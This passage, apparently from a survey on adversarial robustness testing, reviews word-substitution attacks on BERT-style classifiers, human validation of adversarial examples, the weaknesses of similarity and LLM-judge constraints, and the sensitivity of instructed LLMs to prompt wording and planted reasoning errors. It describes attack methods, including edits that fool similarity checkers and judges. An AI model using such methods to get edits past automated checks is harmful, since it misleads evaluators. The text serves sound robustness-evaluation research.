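Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and had ten crowdworkers rate each one. The workers saw both versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("Agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

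They then used further ratings to find the thresholds at which people agreed on average, which were a cosine similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts. The version of TextFooler they started from required only 0.5 between words, lower than the 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' description. They also added LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, and rejected edits that introduced errors it detected. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT in 2020.

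| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film review sentences (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Removing the word threshold had the largest effect, raising the attack's success rate on the film review sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. A better search method made little difference, as genetic search under the same strict constraints succeeded on 12.0% of the sentences.

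These lower rates probably underestimate how often valid edits fool BERT, because a threshold based on average ratings also rejects some good edits. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out that their raters accepted some swaps below the new thresholds. The researchers also changed TextFooler's sentence check to compare each edited version with the original text instead of the previous version. With the thresholds unchanged, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news topics and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

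The grammar check relied on LanguageTool, which misses many errors. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per text. Chiang and Lee also observed that the tightened attack often made this kind of edit. Morris and colleagues' finding that no altered text contained a new grammatical error therefore means only that LanguageTool detected no new ones.

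### How many substitutes are synonyms

Chiang and Lee also examined PWWS, a 2019 attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. They analysed 26,600 swaps in 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT news classifier. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms of the original word as used in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms of it in a different sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

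Lists from embeddings and from BERT contained even fewer synonyms. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the synonym-aware embeddings that TextFooler uses, an average of 1.2 were WordNet synonyms in any of the word's senses. Among BERT's 30 best guesses for a hidden word, the average was 0.4.

These figures describe the candidates before the attack's constraints remove any. They also depend on WordNet and on a program that predicted the sense of each word. A word that WordNet does not list as a synonym may still be harmless in a given sentence, and nobody rated the unlisted words. The counts explain why attacks produce so many bad swaps, but testers need human readers to judge which swaps change the answer.

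### Changed meaning and changed answers

Hauser and colleagues asked people about single swaps. For each of four attacks on BERT, they showed 100 swaps with a few words of context to ten crowdworkers each, who rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average reached 5, "Somewhat Agree". An attack counted as valid only if all its swaps did. If a share $q$ of swaps is valid and the attack changes $i$ words with probability $p(i)$, the estimated share of valid attacks is

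$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

With TextFooler's $q=0.24$, this gives 5.8% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. Across all text lengths, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks were invalid.

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to do the task itself, using nine attacks on sentiment classifiers and texts of up to 50 words. Participants gave the recorded label to 71.9% of altered texts and 88.8% of unaltered ones. In the table below, the first column comes from Hauser and colleagues' ratings, the second from their formula, and the third from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

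| Attack | Valid swaps | Estimated valid attacks | Altered texts that people labelled as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | slightly less than 4% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% |

Both studies rank the attacks in the same order, but their estimates of how bad the examples are differ greatly, mainly because a review can lose much of its meaning and keep its sentiment. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but not really negative. For a sentiment test, the relevant measure is the share of correct labels, and by it most of TextFooler's examples are usable. BAE's examples are not usable, because participants' answers were close to chance.

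Hauser and colleagues' formula also treats swaps as independent. If good swaps cluster in certain texts, more attacks will contain only good swaps than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, if every text had the same number of swaps, 24% of TextFooler's attacks could be valid. Hauser and colleagues instead expect fewer valid attacks than the formula predicts, partly because readers may judge several changes more harshly than one. The 96% to 99% is therefore a rough estimate of how often the meaning changed, not of how often the label was wrong.

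Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people labelled 28% of the altered texts differently, and they attribute all of this to the attacks. But people also disagreed with the recorded label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the edits account for about 17 points. For texts altered by TextFooler, people agreed with the recorded label 85.9% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the result for unaltered texts. That figure is based on only about 210 judgements, however, so TextFooler may still have lowered agreement by several points.

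None of these human studies covers entailment, paraphrase or question answering, where labels are probably more fragile.

### How AdvGLUE filtered its examples

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, a benchmark that covers entailment and paraphrase. They ran word-level and sentence-level attacks on five tasks from the GLUE benchmark against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. An automatic filter kept an example only if it fooled all three targets. The filter also removed word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words, and kept the sentence-level examples that scored highest on BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts.

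Five annotators then judged the examples. Only about 10% of the generated examples received the original label from at least four of them, and Wang and colleagues discarded the rest. Some of the discarded examples may still have had the correct label, since an example also failed if only three annotators chose that label. But ordinary annotator error explains little of the loss. If annotators are right 89% of the time, as Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants were on unaltered reviews, and err independently, the four-vote rule would discard only about 10% of good examples.

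AdvGLUE has 4,978 examples, including some from older sets such as CheckList and Adversarial NLI. ELECTRA, a strong model at the time, averaged 93.2 on GLUE and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. Some of the model errors that attacks had found therefore remained after careful filtering. But the examples had to fool three models first, so the score does not measure how often such errors occur.

### Why similarity scores miss antonyms

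In an example from *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020), the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side" entails the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down". An edit changes the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down", and the entailment model correctly answers "contradiction". But the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses to check sentence similarity, rates the two hypotheses as similar enough to pass, so an attack would count the model's correct answer as an error.

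A simplified encoder shows how this can happen. Suppose it represents a text as the sum of its word vectors, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If an edit replaces $m$ of $n$ different words with new ones, the cosine similarity between the versions is

$$\frac{n-m}{n}.$$

TextFooler compares windows of 15 words. If similarity were simply the share of matching words, one swap would give $14/15$, or about 0.93, whatever the new word meant, which is above TextFooler's threshold of about 0.88. Real encoders are more complex, but shared words still strongly affect their scores. In Chiang and Lee's tests of the Universal Sentence Encoder, swapping in antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as swapping in synonyms. Swapping in random common words left it above roughly 0.80, and many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) found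 in *SenTest* that two other encoders gave similar vectors to a text and to the same words in random order.

Synonym-aware word embeddings handle antonyms much better. Chiang and Lee measured how well the similarity of two words in these embeddings separates correct synonyms from other substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms for the wrong sense of the word. An attack that takes its substitutes from BERT and checks only the whole sentence lacks this word-level check against either kind of error.

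The scores are still useful for ranking candidates, because Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a swap when its word and sentence similarities were higher. Automatic fluency checks have similar limits. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of Dyrmishi and colleagues' altered texts, whereas people who compared them with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

### Attacks on the similarity model

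Morris calls an altered example a second-order adversarial example when it fools the similarity model that enforces the constraint into approving it. He searched for such examples directly, using a program that replaced at least three words with antonyms and kept the result if the similarity score $S(x,x')$ stayed above a threshold $\varepsilon$. The program also used the language model GPT-2 to reject words that were much less likely in context. For comparison, he attacked classifiers with WordNet synonyms under the same thresholds.

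A good similarity model should block antonyms at thresholds that still let synonyms through. Morris scored this ability from 0 to 1, with 0 for a useless constraint. Against a BERT classifier on SNLI, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored 0.73 and BERTScore 0.59. The encoder did better in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and Morris concluded that it was an effective constraint. AdvGLUE used the weaker BERTScore, which is another reason it needed annotators.

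Morris's conclusion is hard to reconcile with Chiang and Lee's results. The two tests differ in which words they replace, since Chiang and Lee changed only words that TextFooler had attacked. Morris also counted every synonym swap that fooled a classifier as a genuine error. Chiang and Lee's analysis of PWWS suggests that many WordNet swaps use the wrong sense, so his count is probably too high. His test shows that the encoder blocks antonyms better than BERTScore does, but it doesn't show that the encoder keeps invalid examples out.

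### Language models as judges

A large language model used as a judge can compare the original and altered texts and explain its verdict, but an attack can fool it too. If the attack keeps trying edits until the target's answer changes and the judge approves, it will also keep edits that the judge wrongly approved, as Rajeev and colleagues' attack on reasoning models did.

A judge similar to the target can also reject good examples. If both models misinterpret a valid edit in the same way, the judge wrongly marks the correct answer as changed and discards the example, even though it has exposed a real weakness in the target. A tester who uses such a judge will underestimate how many errors the models share.

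Current studies divide the work between models and people. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tested how models choose between attending to a person or animal and saving an object. Five people who had not seen any model's output reviewed the test scenes, and at least four had to agree that a scene was suitable. Two models then recorded the action chosen in each response, without being told which system had produced it. A third model settled disagreements, and any remaining cases went to GPT-5.6 Sol or to people. Identifying a chosen action is easier than deciding whether an edit changes an entailment. When checking entailments, a tester can use a model to remove obvious failures, but should measure the model's error rate on examples that people have labelled.

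### A protocol for human checks

The following procedure combines the more reliable parts of these studies.

1. **Sample the successes at random.** If a share $p$ of $n$ sampled texts is valid, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 70% valid, 100 texts give a margin of 9 points and 400 texts give 4.5. Extra annotators make the verdict on each text more reliable, but they do not make up for a small sample of texts.
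2. **Add unaltered controls.** Dyrmishi and colleagues gave each participant five altered and five unaltered texts in mixed order, and never both versions of one text. The controls show how often annotators reject the recorded answer when nobody has changed anything.
3. **Ask for the answer first.** Annotators should do the task without seeing the original text, the recorded answer or the model's answer. For entailment, they need the premise, the hypothesis and the convention about whether both describe the same scene. A "cannot tell" option prevents guesses from counting as valid answers.
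4. **Rate fluency separately.** Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether the text was grammatical, how clear its meaning was and whether a computer had altered it. A text can do badly on all three and still have an obvious answer.
5. **Compare the versions last.** Annotators now see the original too, with the changes highlighted, and rate whether the changes preserve the meaning. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether the texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when most of the words match.
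6. **Include items with obvious answers.** In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. They added a clearer instruction, and used such pairs, along with "sofa" and "couch", to screen out careless workers.
7. **Fix the decision rule in advance.** A reasonable rule is that at least four of five annotators must give the recorded answer. The tester should report separately how many texts failed because annotators disagreed and how many because most of them gave a different answer.

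The report should also state how well annotators agreed. A common measure is $\kappa=(P_o-P_e)/(1-P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected by chance. With two equally common labels, 80% agreement gives a $\kappa$ of 0.6. Agreement on rating scales can be low. In Morris and colleagues' first study, about five of ten workers on average chose the most popular of the five ratings.

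The tester uses the answers from step 3 to decide whether each example is valid, and can then use the share of valid examples to correct the attack's success rate. The ratings of meaning and fluency help explain why examples failed. Collecting five answers on each of 400 altered texts and 400 controls takes 4,000 labels, which would cost \$240 at the six cents per label that Morris and colleagues paid in 2020.

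### When fluency does not matter

A real attacker may not care whether a text reads well. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share illegal PDFs. Those who read the PDFs know that someone has altered them and do not mind as long as they can follow the text. A tester who rejected every clumsy example would underestimate the risk to a filter that looks for such files.

Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that spam, hate speech and fake news must eventually affect a human reader to succeed. Participants suspected a computer of altering 60% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21% of the unaltered ones. A phishing email that looks this odd may get past the filter but fail to deceive the victim. They accept that the criteria depend on the attacker's situation and ask researchers to state which one they assume.

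The correct answer to an altered example has to be clear, even if the text is not fluent. A hateful message that readers no longer recognise as hateful does not count as evading a filter. A nonsense essay that gets top marks from an automatic grader is a valid example, because everyone would agree that it deserves a low mark. Testers have more reason to require fluency when they want to know how a model handles ordinary sentences.

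### Sentence pairs on which models disagree

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) avoid having to preserve a correct answer by asking people for one. They look for pairs of sentences that two language models rank in opposite orders of likelihood, then ask people which sentence is more likely to occur. GPT-2 rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as more likely than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". ELECTRA rated the sentence about rust as more likely, and all ten people who saw the pair chose it too.

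Some pairs came from Reddit comments, and a program wrote others. The program starts from a natural sentence $n$ and replaces words to find a sentence $s$ that one model finds improbable and the other accepts:

$$\min_s \log p_A(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p_B(s)\ge \log p_B(n).$$

The method changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which GPT-2 rated as improbable but ELECTRA did not. With the models' roles swapped, it produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

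100 native English speakers judged sentence pairs used to compare nine models, from simple word counts to GPT-2. Randomly chosen pairs showed no significant differences between the models, because the models usually rated the same sentence as more probable. Pairs chosen to make the models disagree showed clear differences, and GPT-2 matched people's judgments best. But for every model, people tended to prefer a natural sentence to an artificial one that the model had rated at least as probable. An attack that uses such probabilities to check fluency can therefore accept text that people find unnatural.

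Golan and colleagues tested which of two sentences is more likely, not what either one means. A tester could adapt their method to entailment by selecting pairs that two models label differently and keeping those on which readers agree. At least one model must then be wrong on each pair, and the correct answer comes from people who have read the exact text in the test. This method cannot find errors that both models make in the same way, so finding those still requires altered texts with checked answers.

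## Testing language models that are instructed through a prompt

A fine-tuned classifier receives only the text it has to label, whereas an instructed model receives that text in a prompt with a task description and often other material, any of which can affect the answer. Many instructed models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A tester therefore has to choose which part of the prompt to change, and measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

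### The parts of a prompt

A prompt for natural language inference might open with an instruction, such as "Decide whether the second sentence follows from the first". A few worked examples may come next, followed by the item under test (a premise and a hypothesis) and a list of answer options. The layout consists of the line breaks, labels, capital letters and punctuation that arrange these parts.

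| Part | A change that should not matter | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "follows from" becomes "can be inferred from" | The model's grasp of the task depends on the wording of the description |
| Worked examples | the same examples in a different order | The model relies on accidental features of the examples |
| Item | "crowded street" becomes "busy street" | The model is weak in the ability under test |
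| Answer options | "neutral" moves from second place to third | The model prefers certain positions or letters |
| Layout | a colon becomes a dash | The model relies on surface form, or the program that reads its answers is faulty |

Only changing the item, such as the message a spam filter classifies, directly tests a model's ability to do the task. If a new instruction causes errors, the filter's developer can go back to the old one, but the developer cannot control how people word their messages. In a chat assistant, users also write the instruction, so errors caused by changes to either the instruction or the item matter.

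Rewording an instruction also provides less evidence than rewording the items. Rewording 1,000 items gives 1,000 separate perturbations, but putting one new instruction in front of 1,000 items gives only one. Even if the tester measures its effect precisely, another rewording of the instruction might have the opposite effect, so a conclusion about instructions in general requires testing many of them.

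Some changes to a prompt look harmless but alter the correct answer. These tasks commonly define entailment loosely, so that a hypothesis only has to be most likely true. An instruction that asks whether the hypothesis "must be true" sets a stricter standard, and some entailments become neutral. Reordering the worked examples does not change the correct answer, but a wrong label on one of them suggests that the task differs from its description, so a model that follows the label is not clearly mistaken. A tester who reorders the answer options also has to update the recorded answer to match.

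A layout test can also fail because the program that extracts the model's answers misreads them. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had to guard against mistaking the "A" in "Answer: C" for the model's choice.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all variants of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. Some comparisons of prompts have a different purpose. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight reasoning models on questions from the American law school admission test. Its conditions included one with no system prompt and one with a prompt that cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a step-by-step method. A difference between those two conditions would measure the effect of the added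 instructions, not sensitivity to wording.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) groups its perturbations by whether they affect the surface form, the surrounding context or the instructions, none of which should change the model's answer. It also includes unanswerable questions. Testers can detect overstability by changing an answerable question into an unanswerable one.

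### Random variation between identical prompts

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT whether 719 hypotheses from business research were true or false, ten times each with the identical prompt. They used GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. Its answers varied on the remaining 13.2%, compared with 19.8% for GPT-3.5.

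Cicek and colleagues emphasise that the model gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses in 2025. But it got about half of those wrong every time, so it was consistent but inaccurate on that half.

The ten runs of GPT-5 mini with identical prompts had accuracies between 78% and 81%. A drop from 81% in a single run of the original prompt to 78% in a single run of a reworded prompt would therefore be no evidence that the rewording had an effect.

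The procedure's description gives no decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that runs differed even at a temperature of zero, where the model is supposed to pick the most probable token every time. It suggests several possible causes, including how providers batch requests. A tester therefore has to repeat the prompt even at temperature zero.

Let $A$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $x$ the item, $v$ the wording and $\varepsilon$ the random choices in one run. If the tester draws all three independently, the variance of $A$ is

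$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A\mid x]\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_v(\mathbb{E}[A\mid x,v])\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x,v}\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon(A\mid x,v)\big].$$

The three terms measure differences between items, between wordings of the same item, and between repeated runs of the same wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) derives the version for a single wording, which has no middle term. With GPT-5 mini's accuracy of 80%, the total variance is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. The last term averages the variance between runs over all items. This variance is at most 0.25 for the 13.2% of items whose answers vary and zero for the rest, so the term is at most $0.132\times0.25=0.033$, about a fifth of the total. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that 10% to 34% of the variance on creative tasks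 arises within one model.

### A procedure for comparing the two spreads

1. **Fix the set-up.** The tester records the exact model version, the decoding settings, the reasoning effort and the program that reads the answers, and keeps them the same throughout.
2. **Repeat the unaltered prompt.** Five or ten runs per item show how much the answers vary on their own.
3. **Write several variants of one part and check them.** Li and colleagues, in their test of how models choose between protecting someone and saving an object, had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of 285 prompts. Two other models judged separately whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints of the task, and the researchers inspected 50 rewrites themselves. The final comparison used 262 prompts.
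4. **Run each variant as often as the original.** Li and colleagues ran each accepted rewrite four times. Their results supported robustness to these rewrites, but they had only one rewrite per prompt and do not extend the claim to arbitrary rewording.
5. **Compare the spreads.** The wording matters if answers differ more between wordings than between repeated runs of one wording.

For example, suppose ten runs of the original prompt give varying answers on 13% of items, and ten rewordings, run once each, give varying answers on 20%. The rewording then accounts for roughly 7 of the 20 percentage points.

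Search attacks are especially likely to count random errors as successes. If a model has a 2% chance of error on an item whatever the wording, an attack that tries 100 wordings has an 87% chance of getting at least one error. The tester can catch these false successes by running the original text and the apparently successful one several more times.

Attacking only the items that the model answered correctly, as attack libraries do, causes a similar problem. If the model gets an item right 60% of the time, one correct answer is enough to include it, but the next answer has a 40% chance of being wrong even without a perturbation. A tester should select items using one set of runs and measure the baseline on a separate set.

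### Earlier tests of instructions, formats and fixed edits

In 2023 Zhu and colleagues built PromptRobust, first known as PromptBench, to attack the instruction instead of the test item. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) describes PromptRobust's perturbations as ranging from single characters to the meaning and structure of the instruction. Also in 2023, Sclar and colleagues studied the layout of prompts. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), they found that open models given worked examples could be highly sensitive to formatting changes that preserved the meaning, and argued that a score from a single format can misrepresent a model.

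Researchers also ran ChatGPT and other models of its time on AdvGLUE, which includes many examples chosen because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa. A high score therefore shows that a newer model does not share the older models' errors, but an attack designed for the newer model might still succeed.

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, provide evidence of that difference. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Fixed edits, such as typos and synonyms, succeeded on at most 1.15% of inputs. Rewriting guided by a language model succeeded on between 25% and 100%, depending on the model and the task. But some of the rewritten spam messages kept only fragments of the original, and those that lost their offer may no longer be spam.

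### Reworded benchmark questions

Navarro Carranza tested two models with seven billion parameters on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. Each model answered about 300 questions from the easy set and 300 from the challenge set, first in the original wording and then in a paraphrase by the other model, with the answer options unchanged.

| Model | Question set | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
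| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | Challenge | 75% | 69% |

A drop of 6 points on 300 questions is 18 questions, so 18 paraphrases that lost something essential could explain it. The automatic checks required each paraphrase to be long enough and different from the original, but did not compare their meanings. Navarro Carranza checked paraphrases by hand and found that some had added or left out information. The drops are therefore an upper estimate of the harm from rewording alone.

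*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models from 2024 or earlier on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Each model answered the original question and five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. The average model gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling does not explain the changes.

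Accuracy averaged about 59% on the original questions and 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, though the averages may cover slightly different sets of questions. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on random mixtures of the wordings.

The models' ranking changed little. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and $-1$ for reversed ones, stayed above 0.9 on every benchmark. But 34 models form 561 pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0.9 still allows about 28 to change order. The models' average scores also ranged from 24% to 87%, so a drop of a few points could not reverse most pairs. The original wording can separate strong models from weak ones, but may put two models with similar scores in the wrong order.

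Consistency should be interpreted together with accuracy, because a model that always chose the same option would be perfectly consistent. The six weakest models may have done this, since their scores were nearly identical on every benchmark. Consistency correlated negatively with accuracy among models with up to 15 billion parameters ($-0.51$) and positively among larger models ($+0.79$).

Lunardi and colleagues had yet to check the paraphrases by hand. They point out that the first and fifth paraphrases gave the same average accuracy, but that would also happen if both had lost the same amount of meaning. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments. In HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, the model has to choose the best continuation of a passage, and completing an unfinished passage could change which continuation is best.

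### Perturbations that harm one model

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, looked for edits that lower one model's performance without lowering that of its competitors. They used 285 MMLU questions, three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and BAE, an attack that takes its new words from BERT. They added the constraint that the target model had to answer wrongly while the other two still answered correctly.

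| Model | Before the attack | BAE aimed at Mistral-7B | The same, with the added constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 47% | 46% |
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 68% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 64% | 71% |

The constraint hardly reduced the target model's accuracy any further, but it removed the loss of accuracy in the other two models. This is partly due to selection, because the search looked for edits after which those two models still chose the recorded answer. Their answers are also some evidence that the edits are valid. BAE often changes the correct answer, as human checks of its sentiment examples showed, but an edited question probably still supports the recorded answer if two other models choose it.

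An attack can reverse a ranking even without the constraint. When Dubrovsky and colleagues used plain BAE to attack Qwen2-7B, its accuracy fell from 74% to 52%. On the same edited questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 69% to 60%, which put it ahead. The targeted model is at a disadvantage, as it is when people write examples to fool one model. A fairer comparison would attack each model separately with the same constraints and number of queries.

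The attack could edit both the instruction and the question. The results therefore do not show which of the two caused the errors.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

A tester can also alter the steps between the question and the answer. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school arithmetic problem and had them finish it. They ran each model on 100 problems for each type of alteration, once with correct steps and once with altered ones. The table gives the accuracy with correct steps, then with altered steps.

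| Alteration | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.2 | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false calculation | 96% → 78% | 99% → 92% | 80% → 22% |
| A change of units | 95% → 86% | 99% → 91% | 83% → 50% |
| A false equation credited to the problem's author | 96% → 94% | 98% → 98% | 86% → 79% |
| Missing steps | 95% → 93% | 98% → 98% | 78% → 63% |
| Irrelevant remarks | 98% → 97% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 93% |

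In one problem, the planted step gave $42+14$ as 54. GPT-4o mini continued from 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash labelled a false subtraction a typo and recalculated. The average drop of 18 points for false calculations comes mostly from the small models. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not drop, and GPT-5.2's score fell by seven problems.

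The results for changed units are less reliable. Aravindan and Kejriwal note that many of the questions do not specify a unit, so a model that answers in seconds where the recorded answer is in minutes may be right.

This test shows whether a model checks work it receives, which matters when one system passes its steps to another. A model that fails may still understand the original question.

Chen and colleagues attacked small models with short prefixes fitted to each arithmetic problem. To find out how the prefixes cause errors, they used a similar exchange, giving a model the original problem with the reasoning it had written for the attacked version, and vice versa. Qwen3-0.6B, which writes out its steps, solved 70.7% of the original problems with the reasoning it had written for them and 35.3% with the reasoning from the attacked versions. It solved 70.3% of the attacked problems when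 given the reasoning from the original versions, so the prefixes did nearly all their harm by corrupting the written steps.

Latent-reasoning models, which reason in vectors instead of words, did not all behave this way. One such model, CoLaR, fell from 27.3% to 1.0% accuracy on the original problems when given reasoning from the attacked versions. Another, RoT, fell only from 24.3% to 23.7%. Reasoning from the original problems did not help RoT on the attacked ones, where it scored 1.0%, so the attack seems to have bypassed its reasoning altogether.

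The same study allows a fairly close comparison between written and latent reasoning, because CODI, the latent-reasoning model that lost nearly all its accuracy under five added tokens, starts from Llama 3.2 1B. When Llama 3.2 1B reasoned in words, its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 25.3% under the same kind of attack. Much of CODI's loss came from numbers in the prefix. When Chen and colleagues barred the attack from using numbers, CODI's accuracy was 26.0%, compared with 7.8% when the attack could use any token. These models are all very small and the problems are all arithmetic, so the results may not apply to large models or to tasks such as entailment.

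### Tests of newer models

There appear to be no published adversarial tests of the leading models of 2026 on entailment, paraphrase identification or sentiment. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks and mostly from models released in 2025.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) tested GPT-5 on three sets of factual questions, using a model trained to write paraphrases that cause errors. Of the questions GPT-5 had first answered correctly, it got roughly 5% to 10% wrong after one paraphrase. When given five paraphrases of each question, it got at least one wrong for roughly 12% to 26% of these questions.

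On one set, these two figures were 9.8% and 25.3%. If the errors had been independent, five paraphrases would have produced at least one error on about 40% of the questions. The errors are therefore concentrated on certain questions, and GPT-5 may answer some of these inconsistently even in their original wording. Asking each original question five more times would show how many of the errors the paraphrases caused.

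*Brittlebench* (2026) perturbs widely used benchmarks and separates the variance in scores that comes from items, perturbations and repeated runs. Both people and a language model checked the paraphrases. The models tested include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results do not show how it would perform with more.

### Does longer reasoning reduce sensitivity?

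More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, but did not make it consistent on the longest questions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on pairs of logically equivalent questions about what is in front of or behind what, with 200 pairs at each chain length. At a length of 1,024, the model remained nearly perfect with medium or high effort but was consistent on only 78% of pairs with low effort. At a length of 2,048, even with high effort, it answered 94% of the original questions correctly but only 65% of their equivalents. The longest questions were also presented differently, so length may not be the only cause of the gap.

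In *MemoReason* (2026), extra reasoning raised accuracy without making the models more robust. Each model answered questions about real facts and matching questions about fictitious ones. GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.1 points lower on the fictitious questions at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points lower at both medium and high effort, but the differences between these gaps were not statistically significant. Similarly, the version of OLMo-3-7B trained to reason at length scored 15.0 points higher than the other version on real facts and 12.6 points higher on fictitious ones, so the gap between real and fictitious questions grew slightly.

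Lunardi and colleagues also tested a form of longer reasoning by having each model work through a question five times and give its most common answer. For most of the models that could do this reliably, accuracy rose by less than 3%, and consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%. Those models were from 2024 or earlier, and most had no special training in reasoning.

Some apparent benefits of higher effort settings may be random variation. After accounting for differences between repeated runs, *ReasonBENCH* found no reliable difference in answer quality between effort settings, although the models wrote more at the higher ones.

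A perturbation can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), gpt-oss-120b normally wrote about 24,200 tokens per problem, but only 11,900 when the prompt contained a long additional text. Asking for maximum effort raised the lower count only to 13,500. Testers who compare a reasoning model's answers before and after a perturbation should therefore also record the length of its reasoning, since the model may have failed because it stopped reasoning too early.

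## Scoring the test and explaining the failures

After an attack, every test item falls into one of three groups: the model answered it wrongly before the attack, the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one, or the answer stayed correct. All the usual scores come from the number of items in each group, but papers combine these counts differently and sometimes use one name for two different ratios.

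### Accuracy and success rate

Let $N$ be the number of test items, $C$ the number that the model answers correctly before the attack, and $F$ the number of those that the attack flips. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{C}{N},\qquad \text{accuracy under attack}=\frac{C-F}{N},\qquad \text{attack success rate}=\frac{F}{C}.$$

Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, so a reader can calculate any one of the three from the other two. For example, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, which implies a success rate of 85%.

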